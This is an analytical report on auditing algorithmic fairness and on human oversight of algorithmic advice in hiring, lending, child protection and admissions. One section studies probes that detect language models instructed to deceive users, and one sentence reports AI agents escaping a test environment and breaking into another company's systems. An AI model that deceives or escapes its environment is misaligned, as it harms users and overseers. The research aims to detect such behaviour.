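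### Detecting lies

The third task used recorded replies from versions of Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen, four language models whose weights anyone can download. The models had to say whether simple statements, such as "Bishkek is a name of a city", were true. They were instructed either to answer truthfully or to deceive the user. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise got right. There were about 450 statements and at least 5,000 replies for each model. The probe received the question and the reply, but not the instructions.

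These are the average AUROC figures across the four models, with the largest probe:

| What the auditor could see | 100 replies | 3,000 replies |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the reply | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Text and word probabilities | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| The above and one hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| The above and five deeper layers | 0.94 | 0.99 |

A single hidden layer made the biggest difference. With that layer, 100 replies gave slightly better results than 3,000 without it. The deeper layers added little, and a probe 25 times larger raised the average by at most 0.035. Logistic regression, a much simpler method, did about as well as the best probes in almost every case.

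The averages hide a difference between models. For Mistral, 3,000 replies without access to hidden layers gave a better result (0.88) than 100 replies with access to one (0.85), so more data could make up for less access. A rule about access that suits one language model may therefore be too strict or too lax for another.

Goyal and colleagues then tested the same probes on other kinds of lie. In one, a user announces a plan for a cyberattack, and the model denies knowing the answer to a question it can answer. With full access and the most data, average AUROC fell from 0.99 on the original lies to 0.67 on the new ones. In another, the model picks a wrong multiple-choice answer for a user who wants to build a weapon. On these lies, the probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than guessing. On average, training on more of the original lies made probes with hidden-layer access slightly worse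 on the new ones.

The researchers suspect that the probes had partly learned to detect the effect of an instruction to deceive, which most of the new situations lacked. So an auditor could have full access and an almost perfect test result, and still miss the lies that users encounter.

### What the experiment settles

For group disparities, the experiment supports Cen and Alur. An auditor who has to choose between more queries and a view of the hidden layers should usually take the queries. When negotiating access, a company that refuses to open its model can therefore offer a larger query allowance instead.

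For altered answers, the experiment supports Casper and colleagues and weakens one argument for black-box audits. Cen and Alur wrote that the results of such an audit are guaranteed to be faithful to the system's behaviour in practice. That is true only if the answers come from the system that serves the public. In the second task some did not, and the auditor could not tell this from the yes-or-no answers.

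The lie-detection results fall between the two positions. Access to one hidden layer is more than black-box access but far less than Casper and colleagues ask for. Much of their case also concerns things the experiment left out, such as retraining the model, reading its documentation and inspecting its training data. Goyal and colleagues mention an earlier exercise in which a team with a model's weights and training data found the model's hidden objective, while a team that could only query the model did not.

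The small classifiers can't show how many queries a bank's auditor would need. They had five inputs, three hidden layers and only invented data. The auditor knew everyone's group, which real records often omit. The probes were also trained on more than a thousand similar classifiers with known gaps, and nobody auditing a lender has such a collection. The main charts show the best of the 64 runs, so they somewhat overstate typical performance, although a better method might achieve more with the same resources.

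The first task also covered only one measure of fairness. An auditor can't learn from hidden layers which declined applicants would have repaid, so access to the layers wouldn't make it possible to calculate a false positive rate. Measuring a gap precisely also doesn't establish its cause, as the two lenders with identical records showed.

Real auditors face other limits. In 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to Goyal and colleagues, three researchers carried out the only external investigation, working for six days at OpenAI's offices. They had seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report.

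### How many decisions a fairness audit needs

An auditor without a trained probe can compare approval counts in each group. Basic statistics can be used to work out how many decisions the auditor needs to count. Suppose a lender approves 60 percent of group A and 50 percent of group B, and the auditor examines *n* people from each group.

1. The variance of a single yes-or-no decision is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the approval rate. That is 0.24 for group A and 0.25 for group B.
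2. The standard error of the gap, which is the typical size of the chance error in it, is √((0.24 + 0.25)/*n*) = 0.7/√*n*.
3. To test at the 5 percent level, the auditor reports a disparity only if the observed gap is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. A lender with equal approval rates would then fail by bad luck 5 percent of the time.
4. To have 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of detecting the real disparity, the true gap must be another 0.84 standard errors above that threshold.
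5. The true gap of 0.10 must therefore equal (1.96 + 0.84) × 0.7/√*n*. This gives √*n* = 19.6, so *n* is about 385 people per group.

For other approval rates, the formula is

***n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*ᴀ(1 − *p*ᴀ) + *p*ʙ(1 − *p*ʙ)] / (*p*ᴀ − *p*ʙ)²**

Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of people needed, because the gap is squared. If the auditor draws applications at random, the total rises further when one group is small. The table shows roughly how many applications the auditor needs in total, depending on group B's share of them.

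| Approval rates, A and B | B is half | B is 10% | B is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 50% | 770 | 2,200 | 19,800 |
| 55% and 50% | 3,100 | 8,700 | 79,300 |
| 52% and 50% | 19,600 | 54,500 | 495,500 |

In the top right cell, only about 198 of the 19,800 applicants belong to group B. Most of the uncertainty comes from their approval rate, so thousands more applicants from group A barely reduce it. An auditor who can query the model has an advantage over one who has only past records, because they can submit 385 realistic applications from each group, or 770 in total, however rare group B is among customers. But 385 realistic applications from a small group can be difficult to find or construct.

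The law can be vague about these numbers. New York City requires yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools, and its rules call for enough historical data to be "statistically significant". Cen and Alur point out that the rules don't define the term. The rules also forbid auditors to infer a missing race or sex, so applicants who didn't state theirs are left out of the count.

The calculation above tests for any gap. If a regulator tolerates a small gap, the auditor has to show that the true gap exceeds that limit, which is hard when it is close to the limit. Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026), in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, simulated audits that stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. They set a tolerance of 5 percentage points and audited models that predict whether people earn over $50,000. The audits took 191 queries on average when the gap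 between men and women was 17 points, and 2,349 when it was 9 points. In the 9-point case, a quarter of the audits ended without a verdict after 4,000 queries.

With access to the raw scores, the audit needed 708 queries instead of 2,349, a bigger benefit from access than Goyal and colleagues found for fairness. But it then compared men's and women's average raw scores, which is a different test from comparing their yes-or-no results. Access also no longer helped consistently when Pitsiorlas and colleagues looked only at people who actually earned over $50,000. That left fewer people to query, and on one dataset most of the audits based on yes-or-no answers ended without a verdict.

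Choosing queries well can reduce the number needed by more than deeper access does. *Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that trains two stand-in models, one with the largest fairness gap compatible with the answers received so far and one with the smallest. The auditor then submits the texts on which the two models' outputs differ most, and repeats the process until the two gaps are close together. In a test on a hate-speech detector, the fairness gap was how much better the detector separated toxic from harmless comments for some groups than for others. Estimating that gap to within 0.02 took 144 queries, compared with 5,956 for random sampling balanced across groups. For GPT-4.1-mini, a commercial language model used to classify biographies by profession, it took 340 queries, compared with 1,748. The auditor needs a large collection of texts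 to choose from, with correct labels and groups already known.

### Checking that the answers are genuine

All these numbers assume that the auditor receives honest answers. A provider that recognises a test may answer it differently from an ordinary request.

The simplest defence is a spot check against the live service. The auditor includes some cases whose ordinary answers are already known, for example because someone has submitted them through the public service. If the audit gives a different answer, the auditor has reason to investigate. A lender has no public query service, so the auditor might have to send test applicants, as Kim and Eisler propose. A mismatch can have an innocent cause, such as a model update between the two requests.

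Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, give a formula for the chance that spot checks reveal altered answers:

**P(detection) = 1 − (1 − *q* × *m*/*n*)^*k***

Here *n* is the number of cases in the audit, *m* is the number with altered answers, *k* is the number of spot checks, and *q* is the probability that the provider fails to recognise a spot check. Each check catches an alteration with probability *q* × *m*/*n*, so the part in brackets is the chance that one check misses. Raising it to the power *k* gives the chance that all *k* checks miss.

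Suppose the provider has altered 20 of 400 answers and *q* is 0.8. Each check then has a 4 percent chance of detecting an alteration. Five checks detect at least one alteration 18 percent of the time, and 50 checks do so 87 percent of the time. If the provider has altered only 2 answers, 50 checks detect an alteration only 18 percent of the time. Even two alterations can matter when a lender's true gap is barely above the legal limit.

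Hidden test sets make spot checks more effective. In the protocol that Godinot and colleagues propose, the auditor and the provider first agree on a large pool of cases. The provider records the model's answer to every case and commits to those answers, so it can't change them later. The auditor then picks a secret sample and fetches its answers by private information retrieval, a cryptographic technique for reading entries in a database without revealing which ones. Because the provider doesn't learn which cases are in the sample, it would have to alter answers throughout the pool to influence the result reliably. The auditor sees only the answers in the sample, which limits what the provider has to disclose.

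Godinot and colleagues calculated how much hiding the sample helps an auditor catch a provider that tries to conceal half of its parity gap. For a model trained on the COMPAS data and audited for race, hiding the sample raised the chance of detection with 50 spot checks from 68 to 90 percent. For a hate-speech model whose smaller group made up only 8 percent of the pool, the chance rose from 1.5 to 2.8 percent, which is still almost useless. The protocol takes about a tenth of a second to fetch an answer from a one-gigabyte database. But the provider knows the pool, and if the pool doesn't resemble real customers, a good result may be weak evidence of how the system treats them.

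Cryptographic proofs could reduce the need to trust the provider. With a zero-knowledge proof, a company can prove a mathematical statement about its model, such as that its parity gap on certain data is below 5 points, without revealing the model. Godinot and colleagues describe earlier proofs of this kind for the fair training of decision trees, and for audits that keep both model and data secret. A proof about one model doesn't show that customers are treated fairly if the company uses another model to serve them. A 2025 method addresses this by certifying fairness on the data a system receives while in use. These methods need the provider's active cooperation and can require a lot of computation.

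## A European experiment with 1,411 hiring and lending professionals

The audits described so far test a system on its own. When a person reviews its recommendations, the results also depend on which ones that person accepts. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025), researchers at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, tested whether human reviewers stop a discriminatory system from affecting hiring and lending decisions. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, they compared professionals who got advice from a system that used gender and nationality with others who got advice from a system that used neither, or who got no advice.

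### Real applicants and four models

In February 2023, the researchers recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. They wanted the professionals to choose between real people, because experimental economists have a rule against deceiving participants. Each applicant did two tasks:

- **The job task** was to add up as many sets of four small numbers as possible in five minutes, such as 2 + 4 + 3 + 7. The average was 61 correct sums.
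- **The loan task** was to decide how much to repay a lender. The applicant would receive 100 points, worth €4.30, and turn them into 300. They could then return anything from 0 to 300 points. The average was 108.

The researchers used these results to train four random forests, models that combine many decision trees. Two predicted who would be in the top 30 percent at the job task, and two did the same for the loan task. For each task, the "generic" model used age, education, income, gender, nationality and an "interview score" from a short questionnaire about motivation and self-confidence. The "fair" model used the same inputs except gender and nationality.

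The researchers left out the two protected attributes after first trying to cancel out both biases by giving some training examples more weight than others, which didn't produce satisfactory results for gender and nationality at the same time. As Gillis's mortgage simulation showed, other inputs can still reveal a protected attribute, and income could easily be a proxy for gender here. "Fair" in this study means that the model wasn't given gender or nationality, which is a weaker standard than equal results for each group. Leaving them out also reduced accuracy from about 92 to 85 percent for loans and from 91 to 85 percent for jobs.

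### What the professionals saw

In the summer of 2023, 705 bankers and 706 human resources (HR) staff took part online. The researchers gave 477 of them the generic system and 474 the fair one, and left 460 to decide alone. Each group had nearly equal numbers from the two countries and the two professions.

The professionals first stated how important each of the six characteristics was to them and which type of applicant they preferred. Those with a system then saw the same information about it, in the same format. Both generic models weighted gender heavily, in favor of men, and nationality lightly, in favor of Germans. The researchers also told participants that relying on the generic system could lead them to discriminate, and that relying on the fair one would prevent this. Participants answered a comprehension question about whether their system discriminated, and they were free to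 ignore its advice.

Each professional then saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair. The screen listed each applicant's six characteristics, with the system's grade for each one and an overall grade, from −− to ++. In the report's example, a man and a woman are both German and have the same education, income and interview score. The man gets a + for gender and the woman gets a −. He also gets a slightly better grade for age. His overall grade is + and hers is −.

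A reviewer looking at that screen has much more information than the bank employee looking at a score of 44. The reviewer can see from a single case, without any statistics, that the system favors men.

The professionals' pay depended on one of their choices. HR staff earned 4 points for each sum their hire solved correctly, minus a 100-point wage, and bankers earned whatever their borrower repaid.

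### How much the advice changed

The professionals chose the applicant with the higher overall grade only about 55 percent of the time, even when the grades were two levels apart. Choosing at random would have produced 50 percent. The researchers had predicted that the professionals would follow the fair system more often, but the professionals followed both systems equally often.

This habit led to worse results by the experiment's own standards. The table compares the applicants the professionals chose with those the system recommended.

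| Advice | Bankers: points repaid, chosen applicant | Bankers: points repaid, recommended applicant | HR staff: correct sums, chosen applicant | HR staff: correct sums, recommended applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic system | 109.8 | 119.8 | 59.9 | 64.8 |
| Fair system | 107.2 | 114.9 | 59.9 | 61.2 |
| None | 109.1 | – | 59.1 | – |

Without advice, the professionals did no better than chance, and advice didn't improve their results. Following every generic recommendation would have earned HR staff about 84 cents more on average and bankers about 43 cents more. These figures may overstate the systems' performance, because the researchers trained the models on the same 528 people the models then assessed and had no separate group for testing.

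The advice changed whom the professionals chose, even though they ignored much of it. Those without advice slightly favoured women, choosing a woman over an otherwise similar man about 54 percent of the time, according to the report's regression. The fair system removed this preference. The generic system also moved choices towards men, but the researchers' accounts differ on how far. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a conference paper by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues on the same experiment, reports that discrimination against men turned into discrimination against women. The results chapter of the full report describes a reduction in discrimination against men overall, and a reversal only among male professionals.

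The generic system also made people less likely to choose Italians. Italian professionals showed no bias against Italian applicants when deciding alone, but did when they used the generic system. German professionals were biased against Italians without advice and remained so with the fair system, which gave no grade for nationality.

Advice with so little influence could cancel or reverse a preference because the preference was small. Across 10,000 choices between a man and a woman, a fall from 54 to 50 percent would mean 400 fewer women hired.

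The professionals' ratings did not reflect these differences. On a four-point scale, HR staff rated the fair system 0.14 points fairer than the generic one, and bankers rated it 0.03 points fairer. Neither difference was statistically significant, nor were the differences in their accuracy ratings. People who reported relying on the system were no more likely to have followed it, so an employer could not learn how much its reviewers depend on a system by asking them.

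It is less clear what people meant by "fair". Some may have meant that the system was consistent or predicted well. The professionals also didn't all object to discrimination in this setting. When asked whether it was acceptable to choose applicants by gender in the survey, they gave an average answer close to "rarely", one step above "never".

### Three possible explanations

According to the European Commission, one aim of the project was to find out whether people discriminate with AI intentionally or because they trust it too much or too little. The results are consistent with at least three explanations for why reviewers failed to stop the generic system's bias.

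Some evidence suggests **automation bias**, in which people accept advice because it came from a machine, even when they have reason to doubt it. The professionals knew that the generic system discriminated, yet they followed it as often as the fair one, and its grades influenced them even after the researchers accounted for the applicants' characteristics. But people who accept a machine's advice automatically should follow it far more than 55 percent of the time. In the conference paper, the researchers conclude that they found algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a computer's advice even when it would help, rather than automation bias.

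Comparison with the group that received no advice shows that the systems influenced people, and the low rate of agreement rules out blind acceptance. The design can't show whether trust in machines contributed to that influence. To test that, the experiment would have needed another group that received the same grades from a human adviser.

**Agreement between the system and the reviewer** would mean that people followed the generic system mainly when it recommended someone they already preferred. The design is better suited to testing this because the professionals stated their preferences beforehand. The conference paper concludes that people followed the generic system more when its recommendations matched their preferences. This is supported by the finding that the system's tendency to favor men influenced male professionals more than female ones.

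The rest of the evidence is weaker. On nationality, the full report describes a larger shift among Italians in one passage and a stronger influence on Germans in another. If only people who preferred men had followed the generic system's advice to choose men, the gap between their choices and those of people who preferred women should have widened. But the report found that people's own preferences had about the same influence with either system as with none. It seems more likely that the advice moved most people a little, whatever they preferred, and that their own preferences still affected their choices.

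This finding also counts against a worry raised by the economist T. A. Khan that accurate advice from a fair system could help a prejudiced reviewer discriminate more precisely. Suppose a woman's true quality is 7 and a man's is 6, and a reviewer hires the woman only if she seems at least 2 points better. With an accurate system, the reviewer sees a difference of 1 and hires the man. Without it, the reviewer might guess 8 and 5 and hire the woman. In the experiment, people's preferences had no consistently greater effect when they had a system to help them.

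The design can't test the explanation that participants lacked a view of the overall pattern. Nobody in any of the three groups saw how choices added up by gender or nationality, so comparing the groups can't show what effect those figures would have had.

The professionals knew about the system's bias, so this explanation is less convincing for them than it would be for reviewers unaware of the bias. They could still have missed its effect on their own choices. Someone who chooses women 54 percent of the time would choose an average of 6.5 women in 12 mixed pairs, rather than 6. No one could notice that difference from memory, and reliably detecting even a 10-point gap takes hundreds of decisions. Researchers could test the explanation by showing half of the participants a running count of everyone's choices by group and checking whether the generic system had less effect on those participants.

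Follow-up interviews with 13 of the professionals suggest another possibility, that some people noticed the bias and accepted it. Interviewees generally put their employer's instructions ahead of their own view of fairness. "A bank is there to make money, not to help people," one banker said. Interviewees also wanted clearer guidance on when to override a system and feedback on whether decisions had turned out well. Interviews with 13 volunteers can't show how common these views are. If they are common, showing reviewers better figures won't help much unless employers also want them to act on those figures.

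### The University of Washington experiment

An American experiment found that people followed biased advice much more closely. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), by Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 528 people, recruited online, screened résumés for 16 occupations, from housekeeper to nurse practitioner. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) calls the advisers simulated language models, because the researchers chose in advance which candidates the "AI" would recommend.

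In each scenario, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Four of the candidates were about equally qualified men, two of them white and two either Black, Asian or Hispanic. The fifth was clearly unqualified, and the researchers excluded any scenario in which a participant chose him. In the remaining scenarios, participants therefore chose two people from one racial group and one from the other.

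Each participant completed one scenario without advice, then three with advice: one neutral, one moderately biased and one severely biased, in random order. To set the moderate level, the researchers measured how often three real language models favoured white candidates in a résumé-screening test. They also reversed these rates to create moderate bias against white candidates. At the severe level, the system recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other. After exclusions, including some for an error in the recommendations, 1,526 scenarios remained.

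The table shows how often the advice and the participants favoured white candidates. The participants' figures are estimates from the researchers' statistical model.

| Advice | High-status jobs: advice | High-status jobs: people | Low-status jobs: advice | Low-status jobs: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% | – | 41% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% | 50% | 54% |
| Moderate bias for white candidates | 74% | 75% | 77% | 70% |
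| Moderate bias against them | 26% | 25% | 24% | 23% |
| Severe bias for them | 100% | 90% | 100% | 85% |
| Severe bias against them | 0% | 9% | 0% | 14% |

The 90 percent figure is the estimated share of scenarios in which participants chose two white candidates and one other, not the share of chosen candidates who were white.

These results are evidence against the idea that people follow a system because they agree with it. Participants followed the advice in both directions, including against common stereotypes. Their stated beliefs about race, scores on a test of unconscious associations and hiring experience didn't help explain their choices, although Wilson and colleagues treat this analysis as exploratory. Even participants who rated the advice as poor were about 45 percentage points less likely to favour white candidates for high-status jobs when the system recommended only non-white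 ones.

That looks more like automation bias than anything in the European results. But the candidates were equally qualified, so nothing in their résumés contradicted the advice, and using a recommendation to break a tie is reasonable in a single scenario. The discrimination is visible only when someone counts the choices across many scenarios, and participants saw just one with severe bias. The experiment therefore can't separate automation bias from the lack of an overall view either.

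The equal qualifications may also help explain why the American participants followed the advice so much more closely than the Europeans, for whom accepting a recommendation could mean giving up a better-educated or higher-earning applicant. The Americans were under time pressure, and nobody had warned them about bias. They were told the study was about whether AI recommendations resembled people's and made decisions more efficient. The studies differed in too many ways to say which difference mattered most.

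Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* concludes that people "cannot adequately identify and mitigate" AI biases. Its experiment supports the narrower conclusion that people who haven't been told to look for bias mostly don't correct it. The European experiment suggests that a warning may not be enough to change this.

Training might help, but the evidence is weak. HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports that bias fell by 13 percent when participants first took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people connect groups with ideas such as high status. In the paper, the 13 percent refers to a greater willingness to choose candidates who didn't fit stereotypes about a job. Task order had a significant overall effect that depended on the job's status, but none of the individual comparisons was significant.

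### Seventy people with group statistics

People may do better when they can see the overall pattern. Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, gave 35 HR employees and 35 job seekers a dashboard called FairAware. It showed how a system that suggests vacancies to job seekers treated different groups. The researchers invented 10,000 candidates and built in biases related to age, gender and language fluency so they could check the participants' answers.

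The dashboard showed four measures for each group. The first compared the group's rate of suggestions with the average, and the second divided that rate by the most favoured group's rate. At the invented bank, which approved 40 percent of group B and 80 percent of group A, the second measure would be 0.5 for group B. People often treat anything below 0.8 as a sign of discrimination. The other two measured whether similar candidates got the same result, and how often changing a protected attribute, such as gender, would change the result.

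Most participants correctly identified the most disadvantaged group for a characteristic of their choice. HR employees and job seekers did about equally well, and only time spent on the tasks significantly predicted success.

Participants could do this without understanding the measures well. Their median score on a test of understanding was 40 percent before they used the dashboard for the tasks and 43 percent afterwards. Their confidence in their understanding depended on whether they had seen such measures before, not on their test scores. Someone could therefore identify the right group and still misjudge what had gone wrong or how to fix it.

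The task was also much easier than finding bias from scratch, because the dashboard calculated every rate, marked bad values with colours and listed the three worst-off groups on its main page.

The contrast with the other two experiments makes the third explanation more plausible. People who weren't specialists could see a disparity when given counts of the cases, while professionals who saw one pair at a time let a disparity through. But Verheyden and colleagues didn't ask anyone to choose between applicants or override a recommendation. The European professionals knew which group their system favored and followed its recommendations anyway, so people who can identify the disadvantaged group may still not change their own decisions.

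### What small stakes leave uncertain

Adding up numbers for five minutes is very different from a real job, and the professionals had little relevant expertise to contribute. In follow-up workshops, some of them questioned whether income mattered for hiring or education for lending. They also complained that a single interview score lacked context, since they considered the interview the most important part of a real selection process. Unlike a real loan officer, the participants could not obtain information that the system lacked, so the experiment may underestimate how much reviewers improve accuracy.

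The money at stake was also small. Choosing badly cost less than a euro on average, and rejected applicants lost only a chance at a few euros. In a real bank, a bad loan can damage an employee's career, and a discriminatory decision can lead to a lawsuit. Higher stakes might make reviewers examine advice more carefully, but they might also make reviewers more reluctant to override it.

In other ways, the professionals were better placed than most reviewers. The researchers told them plainly whether their system discriminated, which a software vendor is unlikely to do. Comprehension questions had also screened out about a third of the people who started the survey. The result is more worrying because the generic system still influenced choices under these conditions, which should have helped people resist it.

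The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concludes that human oversight alone is insufficient to prevent discrimination. The experiment is good evidence that a warning and the freedom to disagree don't guarantee fair results. It is much weaker evidence of the size of the effect in a real company, where applicants, incentives and consequences differ. Aylin Caliskan, the senior author of the Washington study, told HRD that access to real hiring data is "almost impossible" because of privacy concerns, while a laboratory experiment allows careful control. Field studies observe real decisions but usually can't give two similar groups of reviewers a fair system and a biased one.

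## Reviewers at work in recruitment, child protection and health insurance

People who review algorithmic advice for a living usually know more about each case than the professionals in the European experiment did, and their mistakes matter more.

### Recruiters at Jobindex

Jobindex is Denmark's largest job portal and recruitment agency. When an employer has a vacancy, a Jobindex recruiter looks through a database of more than 180,000 CVs and usually contacts 15 to 25 people. Since 2023, the recruiter has first seen a list of 100 candidates chosen by a recommender system. The recruiter can go through or skip this list before searching the database by keyword, location, education and other filters. The search results hide names, photos and gender.

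In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) analysed 58,765 jobs that recruiters completed between April 2023 and July 2025. Recruiters used the list for 37,070 of these jobs and skipped it for 21,695. Of the two, only Kaya, who works for Jobindex, had access to the data.

Kaya and Bogers measure fairness as a demographic parity ratio, which is the share of available women whom recruiters select divided by the share of available men. If 1,000 women and 2,000 men have CVs online, and recruiters contact 40 of the women and 100 of the men, the shares are 4 and 5 percent and the ratio is 0.8. A ratio of 1 means parity, and a lower ratio means that women are underrepresented. When candidates had not stated their gender, Kaya and Bogers inferred it from their first names. This method was nearly always right for candidates who had stated their gender.

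The table shows average monthly ratios at three stages. A recruiter "views" the candidates whose summaries appear on the screen, "clicks" to read more, and contacts those who seem suitable.

| | Viewed | Clicked | Contacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiter skips the list and searches | 0.687 | 0.693 | 0.813 |
| Recruiter uses the list, then searches | 0.734 | 0.783 | 0.854 |
| *of these, candidates from the list* | 0.650 | 0.743 | 0.791 |
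| *of these, candidates from the later search* | 0.754 | 0.792 | 0.876 |

If Jobindex had automatically contacted the system's top candidates for every job, the ratio would have been 0.699. The system had learned from candidates' responses to recruiters, and Kaya and Bogers suspect that it picked up a bias from the years when recruiters could still see names and photos.

Recruiters contacted the most balanced groups when they considered the list before searching for themselves. The ratio also rose at each stage, which Kaya and Bogers attribute to closer scrutiny.

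The main weakness is that recruiters decided when to use the list, often based on the job's industry or how difficult it seemed. The ratio compares the people contacted with everyone in the database, including people unqualified for the job, so a month with many vacancies for electricians lowers the ratio even if recruiters treat male and female electricians alike. If recruiters tended to skip the list for jobs in male-dominated trades, using the list would look fairer than it was.

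The averages suggest that something like this happened. The system's top candidates had a ratio of 0.710 for the jobs where recruiters used the list and 0.699 for all jobs, which implies roughly 0.68 for the jobs where they skipped it. The two groups of jobs therefore differed by about 0.03 before any recruiter acted. The difference between the two ways of working was only 0.041 (0.854 against 0.813), although the paper's text gives 0.063. Most of the apparent benefit of combining the two could therefore come from the choice of jobs. Jobindex could test this by hiding the list for a random half of its vacancies.

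Another comparison is safer because it stays within the same jobs. Where recruiters used the list, the people they picked from it were more balanced than the system's top candidates, with a ratio of 0.791 compared with 0.710.

How often recruiters contacted women relative to men varied by occupation. In childcare, 64 percent of the CVs were women's, yet recruiters contacted women at only 0.73 times the rate for men. In executive management, where 75 percent of the CVs were men's, they contacted women at 1.39 times the rate for men. Jobindex doesn't know whom employers hired.

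### Call screeners in Allegheny County

When someone in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, reports that a child may be neglected, a call screener decides whether to send an investigator. In August 2016, the county gave its screeners the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which uses the county's records on a family to produce a score from 1 to 20. One of its two models predicts whether the agency will remove the child from home, and the other predicts whether someone will report the child again. The screener sees the highest score that either model gives any child in the family. A removal score of 18 or more makes the case a "mandatory screen-in", which means the screener can decline to send an investigator only with a supervisor's approval.

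After the launch, a technical fault made some database queries return zeros, so the tool scored some families on false information. Researchers could not ethically have introduced such errors on purpose. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores from the correct data and checked how screeners had treated the wrong scores.

Screeners investigated 66 percent of the cases that the tool marked as mandatory, but only 57 percent of those it marked by mistake. They responded more strongly to scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those that should have scored higher and around 30 percent of the others. Social workers who visited these families tended to agree, accepting more than half of the underscored cases for services, compared with 15 percent of the rest.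 When scores were too high, screeners' behaviour clearly differed only in the top band.

The screeners could do this without knowing that a score was wrong. They had heard the call and could open the county's records, which held the correct facts even when the tool was reading zeros. They had also learned to judge cases without a score, before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether people who start the job with a score in front of them will do as well.

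The tool displayed a score without the inputs used to calculate it. De-Arteaga and colleagues think screeners might have discovered the fault if they had seen those inputs. But the screeners might also have trusted the displayed inputs and stopped opening the original records, and would then have missed more high-risk families. A reviewer who sees a system's inputs needs another source to check them against.

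In 2022, Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues studied the tool's effect on racial disparities by comparing screeners' decisions with a hypothetical policy of investigating every child the tool rated high risk. The county then supplied a new dataset and recommended different rules for excluding cases, so Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues repeated the calculations in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (2022). The table shows the percentage of children investigated and the gap in percentage points.

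| | First data: Black | First data: white | Gap | New data: Black | New data: white | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 71.0 | 51.0 | 20.0 | 67.9 | 50.0 | 17.9 |
| Screeners with the tool | 61.8 | 52.8 | 9.0 | 50.2 | 43.1 | 7.1 |
| Screeners before the tool | 52.5 | 41.2 | 11.3 | 50.5 | 42.7 | 7.8 |

In both datasets, the screeners' gap was less than half what the tool alone would have produced. But the county never planned to let the tool decide alone, and in the new data the gap was hardly different from the gap in screeners' decisions before the tool arrived. De-Arteaga and colleagues also found that the tool neither significantly reduced nor increased racial disparities. The screeners seem to have prevented the tool from widening the gap rather than narrowed it.

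The results on accuracy are less stable. In the first analysis, the tool alone was right for 51.0 percent of children and the screeners for 46.5 percent. With the new data, the screeners were right for 50.4 percent and the tool for 48.4 percent, and Stapleton and colleagues no longer claim that either is more accurate. "Right" is also hard to define here, because an investigation can lead to the removal that the tool is meant to predict.

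Critics read the same findings as evidence against the tool. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) argues that the tool made decisions more complicated and left call screeners to correct its bias. It also objects that scoring families by risk draws attention away from the social conditions that bring poor families to the agency's notice. The nearly unchanged racial gap gives some support to the first argument. But the share of investigations that ended without any services fell from 63 to 56 percent after the agency began using the tool, so screeners may have become better at choosing which families to visit.

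All these figures come from the tool's first two years. County staff were still analysing data about it in April 2022, but it is unclear whether screeners use it in late 2026, or in what form.

### A randomised trial in another county

Comparing decisions before and after a tool arrives can't rule out that other changes in the agency caused any difference. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, avoided this problem with a randomised trial (n = 4,681) of a similar tool in a different American county. For a random selection of reported families, the social workers deciding whom to investigate could consult a score from 1 to 20 that predicted whether the agency would place the child in foster care within two years. For the other families, they had only their usual information.

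About five social workers discussed each family together. They had access to the new allegation, the family's history and other records, and they were free to ignore the score. They consulted it in at least 73 percent of the decisions where it was available.

Grimon and Mills then linked the children to hospital records, which don't depend on the agency's own judgement. Children in the group where teams had the score had 21 percent fewer hospital admissions for injuries, even though the agency investigated the same share of families in both groups. With the score, teams also investigated fewer low-scoring Black children, with no detectable increase in harm. Black children made up only 4 percent of the sample, so this result is less certain.

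The teams did not achieve this by investigating more children with high scores. Their discussion notes suggest that the score saved them some of the searching through a family's history, so they could focus more on what it didn't cover, such as a recent change at home. In the researchers' simulations, teams with the score also did better than the score alone.

This is better evidence for human review than anything from Allegheny, because it measures what happened to children. But it doesn't show which feature mattered, because the teams had a score, outside information, colleagues and full discretion all at once.

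### Two scores for the same college applicant

Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, tested whether the particular score reviewers see affects their decision. They worked with a highly selective American university that had stopped requiring standardised tests during the pandemic and wanted help deciding which applications needed attention.

The researchers trained two models to predict admission, one on the 2020–21 applicants and the other on those applicants and the previous year's. The models were about equally accurate, but their predictions for individual applicants often differed, an example of model multiplicity. Each model gave every applicant a score from 1 to 10. For each of 19,545 applications in the 2022 cycle, admissions officers saw the score from one model, chosen at random. This let the researchers vary the scores without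 giving anyone a score from a model known to be worse.

The two scores differed for 14,305 applicants. Officers admitted 4.4 percent of these applicants when they saw the higher score and 4.0 percent when they saw the lower one. The difference of 0.42 percentage points was not statistically significant. If officers were following the score, the difference should have grown as the gap between the two scores widened, but it did not do so consistently.

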